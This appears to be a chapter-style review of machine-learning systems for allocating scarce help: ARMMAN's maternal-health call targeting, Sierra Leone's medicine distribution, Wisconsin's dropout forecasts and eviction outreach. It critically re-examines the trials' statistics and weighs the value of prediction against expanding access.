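About 22 percent of the mothers who sign up for ARMMAN's weekly automated messages drop out within three months. SAHELI, the system that chooses which mothers health workers should call, went into regular use in April 2022 and has covered more than 350,000 mothers. It ranks them by the Whittle index, the priority score described earlier.

The trials count a mother as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. An *engagement drop* is a week in which a mother who was engaged at the start of the study is not engaged. A week in which a mother who was not engaged at the start is engaged counts as minus one drop. A mother who stops listening after week 4 of a ten-week study adds six drops, so preventing one drop means one more week of listening.

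The 2026 chapter by Verma and colleagues describes a seven-week pilot with 23,003 mothers in three groups: one received calls chosen with two-stage training, one received calls in rotation, and one received no calls. Compared with no calls, two-stage training cut engagement drops by 32 percent (p = 0.044) and rotation cut them by 5 percent (p = 0.74). The difference between two-stage training and rotation was less clear (p = 0.098). *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* (2023) used records of 2,252 mothers from the same programme and found that calling in rotation did about as well as calling at random. Calls therefore seem to achieve little unless something guides the choice of whom to call.

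Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023) then compared the two kinds of training in *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*. They randomly assigned 9,000 mothers to three groups of 3,000. In each of two groups, health workers called 300 mothers a week for six weeks. A forecaster with two-stage training was used to choose the mothers in one group, and a forecaster trained with decision-focused learning was used in the other. The third group received no calls. Both forecasters were the same type of neural network and used the same ranking rule, so only the training objective differed. The researchers tracked listening for ten weeks.

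| | Two-stage training | Decision-focused learning |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement drops prevented, compared with no calls | 181 | 560 |
| Cut in the 1,765 drops of the group without calls | 10% | 31% |
| p-value against no calls | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| Extra weeks of listening per call | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The 2026 chapter also describes the 560 drops as prevented "compared to the TS group" (two-stage training), but the 2023 paper and the percentages show that 560 is the difference from the group without calls. The difference between the two methods is 379 drops.

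The p-values imply a standard error of about 250 drops for each figure. The 95 percent interval for decision-focused learning therefore runs from a 4 percent cut to a 60 percent cut, and the interval for two-stage training runs from an 18 percent increase to a 39 percent cut. The gap of 379 is about 1.5 standard errors, which would give a p-value of roughly 0.13 in a direct test. The trial is good evidence that calls chosen with decision-focused learning work better than no calls, but weaker evidence that they work better than calls chosen with two-stage training. (A footnote to the significance tests refers to an erratum in the paper's appendix, so the exact p-values need some caution.)

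Two-stage training prevented the loss of about 0.06 weeks of listening per mother in this trial and 0.08 in the pilot, which is nearly the same. The percentage cuts were much further apart, at 10 percent here and 32 percent in the pilot, because mothers without calls lost about 0.59 weeks each in this trial and only about 0.26 in the pilot. The studies also lasted different lengths of time and enrolled different mothers. Comparing the 31 percent cut from decision-focused learning with the pilot's 32 percent from two-stage training would therefore wrongly suggest that the two methods are equally good.

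Standard statistical tests assume that one mother's outcome doesn't depend on another's, but mothers in the same group compete for the same calls. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* that the confidence intervals in the original trials had not been proven valid. Comparing whole groups also adds noise from mothers whom the system would never have called. They instead compare the called mothers with mothers in the no-call group whom the same system would have called. In simulations, this made the confidence intervals about a third as wide. Re-analysing the 9,000-mother trial this way confirmed its original conclusions.

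*Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023) applied another noise-reducing method to the same pilot data and estimated that two-stage training had prevented 815 drops by week 7, nearly a third more than the 622 first reported.

In the trial, health workers called 10 percent of each treated group every week, and 60 percent over six weeks, but ARMMAN can normally call only 2 to 4 percent of mothers a week. The choice of whom to call matters less when most people eventually get a call, so the trial may understate the value of good targeting in ordinary use.

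### Whom each method chose

After the trial, Verma and colleagues used the mothers' actual behaviour to estimate which of them should have ranked highest each week. Decision-focused learning had chosen 41 percent of these mothers and two-stage training 22 percent. Random selection would have chosen roughly 10 percent. The estimates are rough because each mother got at most one call, so her record contains at most one response to a call.

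Decision-focused learning led to better choices of whom to call, despite less accurate forecasts. Its forecast probabilities were off by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.25 for two-stage training. It was slightly more accurate only for the mothers who should have ranked highest, with an average error of 0.35 against 0.37. Its Whittle indices formed separate high and low clusters, and most of the calls went to mothers in the high cluster. Two-stage training produced a single cluster, with no clear gap between mothers to call and the rest.

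The training data help explain the difference. They covered 19,944 mothers over five weeks, and only 3 percent of the recorded week-to-week changes followed a call. A model trained for accuracy therefore learns mostly how mothers behave without calls, while the Whittle index depends on how much a call changes that behavior. In the researchers' simulations, the advantage of decision-focused learning shrank as data were added.

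The simulations also tested models trained for the wrong budget. With 100 mothers and 20 calls to make, models trained for budgets of 2 to 80 calls did up to 6 percent worse than the best model. The loss was much larger when the price changed in the previous section's severity example.

Individual calls also seemed to work better when decision-focused learning chose the recipients. Mothers listened to 17 seconds more of each message, which lasts about a minute, in the two weeks after a call than in the two weeks before it. With two-stage training the increase was 7 seconds, and the difference between the methods was statistically significant. But a mother who has just stopped listening may start again without a call, so if one method picked more such mothers, its calls would look more effective than they were. The comparison with the group that received no calls avoids this problem.

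Better forecasts may matter as much as the training objective. The Whittle index used here assumes that next week's listening depends only on this week's and on whether the mother gets a call. *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* drops this assumption and forecasts from eight weeks of each mother's history. In its evaluation on ARMMAN's records, mothers heard 7,851 more messages with this method than with no calls. The Whittle index alone achieved about 4,100 of that gain, and the richer forecasts added the other 3,736. No field trial has yet compared the two methods.

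### From listening to health

Listening to messages matters only if it changes what mothers know or do. In *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024) assigned 60,464 mothers to two groups. Health workers made about 12,000 calls to the first group, using decision-focused learning to choose whom to call, and none to the second. Listening rose significantly, but a later survey found no clear difference in health knowledge or behaviour.

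Only 3,376 of the 6,448 mothers contacted for that survey picked up, and the researchers had to match mothers from the two groups to make them comparable. The final analysis kept only 218 pairs in which the called mother's listening had improved relative to others. This should have favoured the calls, because it compared mothers for whom a call seemed to work with ordinary mothers, but the differences were still too noisy to be conclusive.

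A larger study of 34,453 mothers followed. In the treated group, about 35 percent received a call. The system also listed the mothers in the control group it would have called. Three months after the due date, interviewers who didn't know which group a mother was in phoned and questioned both the mothers who had been called and those on the control list. The 2026 chapter reports scores for three questions.

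| Question | Score without a call | Score with a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron tablets after delivery | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium tablets after delivery | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |

The chapter describes all three improvements as statistically significant, but the p-value for iron is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The survey also asked about other topics, and if it had 20 questions, as the earlier one did, on average one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. The answer about birth weight counted as correct if the baby weighed at least 2.5 kilograms, so this score may partly measure the babies' weight and not only the mothers' knowledge.

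Interviewers completed the survey with 1,554 of the 3,024 people they called, or 51 percent. If a call from a health worker made some mothers more willing to answer, respondents in the treatment and control groups may differ in ways other than having received that call. Because the control group received no calls from health workers, the study measures the effect of calling the mothers that decision-focused learning picks. It can't show whether two-stage training would have led to the same health gains.

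### Medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's National Medical Supplies Agency used to divide its free medicines among 16 districts every quarter, and each district then divided its share among its clinics. Staff relied mainly on an Excel tool, but district managers often changed its results because they thought it misjudged what clinics needed. The new system uses its demand forecasts to allocate the national stock directly to every clinic.

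*Improving Access to Essential Medicines in Sierra Leone via Machine Learning*, by Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, describes the rollout. It is a preprint of the article that Chung and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. In May 2023 the government introduced the system in five districts chosen by a randomised schedule. These districts had 312 facilities, and the other 11 districts, with 746 facilities, served as the control group. The government had already fixed the total supply and the amounts for the control districts, and the treated districts shared the rest.

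In their main analysis, Chung and colleagues estimate that the system raised consumption of the allocated medicines by 19 percent (p < 0.01). They used *synthetic difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in consumption at the treated facilities with the change in a weighted mix of control facilities whose consumption moved in parallel before the rollout. A simpler version without the weights gave 21 percent, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 8 to 34 percent.

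More consumption is not the same as better health, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Transforming Health Care Logistics With Low Cost AI*, an account from the researchers' own university, calls it a proxy for access. The estimate also has several weaknesses:

- The government assigned districts, not facilities, to the new system, and only five received it. The statistical method treats each facility as a separate case, so a local event that affected a whole district could make the result look more certain than it is. A presidential election, for example, delayed deliveries in three of the five.
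- The main estimate relies on a single quarterly distribution.
- Many records were missing. When the researchers filled the gaps in three different ways, the estimated effect stayed positive but shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08 on their scale, compared with 0.12 in the simpler analysis. Some shrinkage is to be expected, because filling gaps with typical values makes facilities look more alike.

According to the preprint, the researchers subtracted each product's average consumption and divided by its standard deviation. Zero on that scale means average consumption, so percentages are misleading. A clinic that moved from 0.5 to 0.6 for the deworming drug albendazole would have risen by 20 percent on the scale, but only from about 500 to 540 tablets a month, or 8 percent. However, the averages plotted for both treated and control facilities lie between 0.4 and 0.7, which would be odd on a scale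 centred on zero. The researchers may therefore have only divided by the standard deviation, in which case the 19 percent is an ordinary percentage.

District managers could override the system's allocations. For the three districts that followed the system most closely, the preprint estimates a much larger gain of 36 percent. This figure is probably too high. The method assumes that the other two districts gained nothing from the system, although their allocations differed from its recommendations by only 7 and 11 percent on average. It therefore attributes any gain in those two districts to the other three.

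### Clinics with poor records

Clinics in poorer areas tend to have fewer and less reliable records, so their forecasts are noisier. Chung and colleagues had an average of only 28 usable monthly observations for each combination of clinic and product, so they trained one forecaster on data from all clinics. Forecasts for a clinic with few records could then use patterns from similar clinics.

They also dropped the censored months, in which a clinic ran out of stock. But this removes the most data from the clinics that run short most often. To compensate, they built a second, very simple forecast that did not use the clinics' own records to tell them apart:

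1. They estimated the area that each clinic serves from satellite images and travel times.
2. They estimated how many people live there, and what share are women and children, from population maps and the 2015 census.
3. They multiplied the result by the average demand per eligible person for each product.

They then added these simple forecasts to the training data as artificial observations. These have little influence on the forecast for a clinic with many real records, but pull the forecast for a clinic with few towards the level that its population suggests. This is a form of shrinkage towards a figure specific to each clinic instead of a common average, so a large clinic with poor records doesn't end up with a small clinic's forecast.

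At facilities that had run out of a product at least once before the rollout, consumption rose by 44 percent (p < 0.01). Chung and colleagues take this as evidence that the system made access more equal. But the group includes 811 of the 1,058 facilities (77 percent), so the result is weak evidence about the worst-supplied clinics in particular. Given an average gain of 19 percent, consumption at the remaining facilities probably rose little or fell. Some of that may be intended, since the system moves stock away from clinics that have plenty. The study's tests don't show how much of the gain at poorly supplied clinics came from the population forecasts.

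### The national rollout

The government extended the system to all public facilities from the third quarter of 2023, and all districts reported that they followed its allocations fully. The system is a government-owned web application that costs $30 a month in server fees and needs no extra staff. The preprint reports that it covers 3.7 million women and young children, but *Data from: Improving access to essential medicines* (2026), the data release for the published article, gives 2 million.

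Once every district used the system, no control group remained. To include the national phase, Chung and colleagues compared the medicines that the system allocated with 25 products that the government distributed in other ways. The estimated gain was 48 percent in the preprint's main text and 40 percent in its supplement. Both figures are less reliable than the district comparison because supply varied widely across products and over time. Average supply of folic acid, for example, fell from 7.5 million tablets before the rollout to 2.2 million afterwards. In the last quarter of 2023, the government had too little stock to make any allocation.

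### What produced the gain in Sierra Leone

The field study compares the old procedure with the whole new system, so it can't separate the effects of the optimiser, the forecasts and decision-focused learning. Chung and colleagues' test on past data gives some indication of these effects. They calculated how much demand each of several methods would have left unmet, using budgets at the low end of what the agency had received. The table shows each method's unmet demand as a multiple of the full system's.

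| Method | Unmet demand, full system = 1 |
|---|---|
| Full system, with decision-focused weights | 1 |
| Same system, forecaster trained for accuracy | 1.05 |
| Stock divided by population, with no optimiser | 1.4 |
| Optimiser with separate forecasts fitted to each clinic's records | 5.6 |
| Optimiser with a three-month average as the forecast | 8.3 |
| An existing decision-focused forest that could not share data between clinics | 12.5 |
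| Excel tool | about 50 |

The Excel tool also used a three-month average as its forecast, so the drop from about 50 to 8.3 comes mainly from the optimiser and from allocating to clinics directly. Better forecasts, which pool data across clinics, account for the drop from 8.3 to 1.05. Decision-focused learning cuts a further 5 percent, compared with about a third in the earlier tests on ten facilities at a time. The existing decision-focused forest did much worse than the ordinary forest, so in this test sharing data between clinics mattered more than training on the decision.

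The Excel figure probably exaggerates how badly the old procedure worked, because it leaves out the changes that district managers made by hand. A fifty-fold difference in unmet demand is also hard to reconcile with a 19 percent rise in consumption, unless the old procedure worked far better in practice than the Excel figure implies. Dividing stock by population, which needs neither clinic records nor an optimiser, came within 40 percent of the full system, which is a further reason for caution.

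## Better forecasts compared with a larger budget

A programme can do more good by improving its forecasts, serving more people or improving the service. Suppose 1,000 people could receive a service whose benefit is normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the programme has 50 places. Its forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the true benefits, so they explain a quarter of the variance. Choosing 50 people at random would produce a total benefit of 50 on average, while choosing the 50 with the highest forecasts would produce about 102.

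| | Total benefit, mean of 1 | Gain | Total benefit, mean of 0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 places, correlation 0.5 | 101.6 | | 51.6 | |
| 50 places, correlation 0.6 | 111.9 | 10% | 61.9 | 20% |
| 60 places, correlation 0.5 | 119.6 | 18% | 59.6 | 15.5% |

If the mean benefit is 1, the ten extra people gain 1.8 each, close to the 2.03 each gained by the first 50, so adding places is better than improving the forecasts. If the mean is 0, the service harms as many people as it helps, and the total gain comes entirely from the forecasts. The two options tie at a mean of about 0.23. ARMMAN's calls seem closer to a mean of 0, since calls made in rotation achieved little.

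The comparison also depends on prices. The better forecast is worth about six extra places when the mean benefit is 1 and about 13 when it is 0. Improving the forecast might require a survey of all 1,000 people. With a mean of 1, the survey would be worthwhile only if it cost less per person than about 0.6 percent of the price of a place, or a little over a dollar if a place costs $200. A third option is to improve the service. Raising the mean benefit from 1 to 1.2 adds 10 to the total, about as much as the better forecast.

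### The ratio of access to prediction

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, derives the formula behind these figures. If a programme serves a share α of the population, the benefit per head of the whole population is

αμ + γσφ(z),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the benefit, γ is the correlation between forecast and benefit, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off, which is 0.103 when α is 5 percent. The first term is what a random choice would achieve, and the second is what the forecasts add.

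Perdomo's *prediction-access ratio* is the gain from a small increase in α divided by the gain from an equal increase in γ. When places are scarce and the mean benefit is small compared with its spread, the ratio is roughly γ/α, or 10 in the example. Perdomo concludes that when forecasts explain even a small part of the variance and resources are very limited, expanding access adds far more benefit than improving the forecasts.

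However, the size of the ratio depends heavily on its units. Raising α from 5 to 6 percent increases the budget by 20 percent, while raising γ from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the correlation by only 2 percent. If the mean benefit is 0, the formula implies that a given *percentage* increase in γ always adds more benefit than the same percentage increase in α. Perdomo accounts for the units by multiplying the ratio by the relative cost of the two improvements, so a planner needs both the ratio and the relative cost to choose between them.

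Perdomo also studies all-or-nothing benefits, such as graduating or not, and proves that for very small budgets the ratio is even larger. At ordinary budgets, treating benefits this way makes little difference. If 10 percent of people would benefit, the programme serves 1 percent and γ is 0.5, the ratio computed exactly is about 37, compared with 44 in the first model with a mean of 0.

Perdomo assumes that the service helps a large part of the population, that the planner knows the costs, and that the forecaster can estimate the service's effect directly. The analysis excludes cases such as invasive medical tests, where a forecast also helps rule out people whom the test would harm.

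Hardt and Casacuberta (2026), in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, consider a planner who estimates a treatment's effect in each of M groups and then treats the groups with the highest estimates. Estimating every effect to within ε takes about M/ε² observations. Coming within a fraction ε of the best possible total effect takes only about M/ε, if the effects are spread smoothly around the cut-off for treatment. For ε = 0.05, that is 20 observations per group instead of 400, ignoring constants.

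The saving arises because estimates that are off by up to √ε can misplace only groups within about √ε of the cut-off. These make up roughly a share √ε of all groups, and each mistake loses at most about √ε, so the total loss is about ε.

### Finding the worst-off

Many agencies aim to find the people in greatest need rather than to maximise total benefit. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) therefore measure success as the share of the worst-off group that the agency screens. They applied this measure to German records covering 274,515 jobseekers, aiming to find those who would stay unemployed for more than a year, about 15 percent of cases.

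The model explained 15 percent of the variance in how long people were out of work, which is typical for forecasts of this kind. Screening the 10 percent of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment found 28 percent of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25 percent found 56 percent. To find three quarters of them, an employment office would have to screen about 40 percent of jobseekers.

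If outcomes are normally distributed and an office screens 15 percent of jobseekers using forecasts that explain 15 percent of the variance, screening one more percent of jobseekers finds another 1.6 percent of the worst-off group. Explaining one more percentage point of the variance finds another 0.7 percent. The office should therefore expand screening unless that costs more than about 2.4 times as much as improving the forecasts. Unlike in the first example, both changes are the same proportional increase, from 15 to 16 percent, so the choice of units doesn't explain the larger gain from screening.

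Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because small improvements matter most when the forecasts explain almost nothing, or when they are almost perfect and the office can screen exactly as many people as it wants to find. The first result depends on measuring improvement in explained variance. Explained variance is the square of the correlation, so an increase from 0 to 1 percent raises the correlation from 0 to 0.1.

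The researchers also compared their model with a decision tree four levels deep, which fits on a sheet of paper. The tree identified 1 to 8 percent fewer of the high-risk jobseekers, depending on how many people the office screened. An office can compare the cost of running the complex model with the cost of the few extra interviews needed to make up the difference.

This measure counts the people an agency finds, not how much it helps them, and it treats screening someone who doesn't need help as harmless. That makes extra screening look better than it would if every interview took a caseworker away from someone else.

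### Wisconsin's dropout forecasts

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a forecast of each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data. The system used more than 40 features and sorted students well. About 97 percent of students it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70 percent of those it labelled high-risk.

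It is less clear whether the labels helped anyone. The system assigned them by applying thresholds to a continuous score, so students just above and just below a threshold were nearly alike but got different labels. Perdomo and colleagues compared these two groups and estimated that a higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 percent. The 95 percent interval ran from −2 to 12 percent, which is compatible with both a useful effect and no effect.

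They then asked whether the state needed individual forecasts. A model that used only facts about the school and district, such as size, budget and average income, was almost as accurate as one that also included test scores, absences and disciplinary records. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated that, among students in the same school environment, individual features do little to improve predictions of who will graduate. Five schools account for 10 percent of the state's dropouts.

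The argument for targeting schools also assumes that the help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. Under that assumption, the forecaster only has to avoid the students who would graduate anyway, and school-level data are good enough for that. If tutoring helped only students just short of graduating, the case for targeting whole schools would be weaker. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

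Poor forecasts don't seem to explain the uncertain effect. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did. If the labels led to little extra help, making them more accurate would not have changed that. In an interview with the news site The Markup (2023), Perdomo argued that school-level forecasts would be easier to act on.

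### Choosing people or choosing neighbourhoods

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, turn the question raised by Wisconsin into a general model. People belong to groups of equal size, such as schools or neighbourhoods. Help raises a person's welfare by a fixed amount, up to a maximum, so people who are already well-off gain less. A programme with budget B can either pay a price p for individual forecasts and spend the rest on the people with the lowest forecast welfare, or buy no forecasts and help the groups with the smallest share of well-off people.

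Individual forecasts cost money, and helping whole groups wastes some help on people who don't need it. In the simplest version, the programme helps everyone in the chosen groups, and the groups' shares of well-off people are evenly spaced between ρ(1 − g) and ρ(1 + g), where ρ is the average share and g measures inequality between groups. If C is the cost of helping everybody, choosing groups is at least as good whenever

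p/B ≥ ρ(1 − g(1 − B/C)).

The right side is the average share of well-off people in the chosen groups, so it is also the largest share of the budget that could be wasted. The table assumes that 40 percent of people are well-off and shows the share of the budget that forecasts must cost before choosing groups is sure to be the better option.

| Share of well-off people in different groups | Budget covers 10% of people | Budget covers 50% of people |
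|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 50% | 31% | 35% |
| From 0% to 80% | 4% | 20% |

Individual forecasts are a better choice than targeting whole groups when the forecasts are cheap, the groups are alike and the budget is large. Greater inequality between groups makes group membership more informative, which lowers the forecasting cost above which targeting groups is better. A larger budget raises this threshold, because the programme has to move on to better-off groups. A forecasting system can also cost about the same for a hundred places as for ten thousand, which favours forecasts in large programmes.

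Shirali and colleagues illustrate the model with school districts, using household income as a stand-in for welfare and assuming that forecasts cost 20 percent of the budget. Choosing districts works better around Los Angeles and in New York State, while choosing individuals works better in Utah, where the districts are more alike.

The general theorems give conditions under which one method beats the other for *every* set of groups with a given level of inequality. Individual forecasts that don't meet these conditions may still be the better choice in a particular city. The illustrations also assume that school staff can leave out the best-off 30 percent of students with almost no mistakes and at no cost, so the group method includes some free individual targeting.

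Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025) raise this objection in *Who Pays the RENT?* and test the question on a different problem, eviction outreach in St. Louis, where workers go door to door to tell tenants at risk about the help available. Visiting the next building costs less than travelling to another neighbourhood, which favours covering whole neighbourhoods. The city is also among the most segregated in the United States, so Shirali and colleagues' model might seem to favour neighbourhoods too.

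Targeting individual buildings did much better than targeting whole neighbourhoods. In St. Louis County, 24.7 percent of the buildings flagged as high-risk had an eviction filing in the test period, compared with 0.5 percent of the others. Suppose a visit cuts the chance of eviction by 30 percent. With a budget that would cover every building in three neighbourhoods, visiting flagged buildings would then prevent 67 evictions, and visiting whole neighbourhoods would prevent 12. Neighbourhood visits came close only in the county, with a small budget, very high travel costs and a rule that workers must visit the riskiest buildings first. Because the 30 percent is assumed, these figures compare ways of choosing buildings but don't show that the visits work.

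Mashiat and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how travel costs work and how scattered the risk is, even in a segregated city. Another possible reason, based on Shirali and colleagues' own formula, is that evictions are rare. Suppose 5 percent of households need help, ranging from 10 percent in the worst neighbourhood to none in the best. A programme that covers the worst neighbourhoods wastes about 90 percent of its visits, so perfect individual forecasts would be worth buying even if they took most of the budget. Poverty in a poor school district is common enough that helping everyone there wastes much less.

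Jacobsen and Kohli's privacy study extends the same model. Receiving aid can itself reveal that someone is poor, so they use a form of differential privacy in which each person learns only their own result. They find that the strength of the privacy protection has little effect on which method is better, even though choosing groups needs less personal information. Choosing groups still does better when budgets are small, data are expensive, average welfare is low, inequality is high and individual welfare is hard to predict.

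### Waiting for more accurate forecasts

A programme can also improve its forecasts by waiting for more data, but the ranking can still get worse, as an earlier section explained. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* proves this and also works out when to spend the budget.

The earlier example had 100 tenants with a 50 percent chance of eviction each year and 100 with a 10 percent chance. Suppose a grant protects a tenant completely for the rest of a four-year period. At the start, the programme can't tell the groups apart, so it chooses at random. After two years it can tell them apart perfectly, but only about 25 high-risk and 81 low-risk tenants remain.

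| Number of grants | Evictions prevented by choosing at random now | Evictions prevented by choosing perfectly after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 32.0 | 23.5 |

Waiting is slightly better with 10 grants, but with 50 the programme does better by choosing blindly at the start, because after two years there aren't enough high-risk tenants left to use the grants. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that there is a time after which waiting can't help, and that it comes earlier when the budget is larger or when risks vary more between people.

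### The case against predictive optimisation

A broader criticism is that organisations should not, by default, use individual forecasts to make decisions about people. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use "predictive optimisation" to mean automated systems that apply machine learning to forecast a person's future and then make decisions about that person. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 such systems and examined eight of them closely. They argue that any such system should count as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids seven recurring flaws. In the 2024 journal version, they write that these flaws cause predictive optimisation "to fail on its own terms".

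Besides the flaws already described, such as training on cost instead of illness and forecasts that change the outcomes they predict, some tools are inaccurate in the field. The health software company Epic said its sepsis tool had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning it would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't about four times in five. A 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Some American courts use a risk tool in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so these courts detain too many people.

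Even accurate forecasts would leave two problems. People need a way to challenge a decision, and providing one reduces the savings that justified automation. In the Netherlands, a fraud-detection algorithm led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, many of whom had no way to correct the data. People may also change their behavior in response to the rule. A proposed American score for allocating kidneys by expected years of life gained would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would have been more likely to get a transplant.

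The eight systems include tools for setting bail, investigating families, hiring and pricing loans. A false alarm can put someone in jail when the tool informs bail, or intrude on a family's privacy when it informs an investigation. Only a few of the systems, such as the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied and a tool for supporting college students, allocate scarce help, where a false alarm wastes a place. The criticism therefore applies less directly to programmes that allocate help, although people they wrongly pass over still miss out on it and may have no way to appeal.

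The main defence comes from work on *prediction policy problems*, a term Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2015. Perdomo describes these as policy questions that forecasting can answer without a separate study of cause and effect. One example is giving scarce vaccines to the people at highest risk of severe lung disease, as long as the benefit of vaccination rises with risk.

At least one of the seven flaws is also easier to fix than Wang and colleagues suggest. They regard the flaws as inherent and hard to remove by changing a system's design, but a new training target alone removed most of the measured bias from the health-care algorithm.

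A programme that rejects forecasts must still choose people some other way, and the results vary. In St. Louis, covering whole neighbourhoods would have prevented far fewer evictions than using forecasts, whereas in Wisconsin school-level data would probably have worked as well as individual scores. Wang and colleagues' demand that developers justify their systems is therefore reasonable, and a trial against a simpler rule with the same budget would provide much of that justification. Even after ten years of forecasts, Wisconsin couldn't have supplied all the evidence, because nobody had recorded what schools did for the flagged students.
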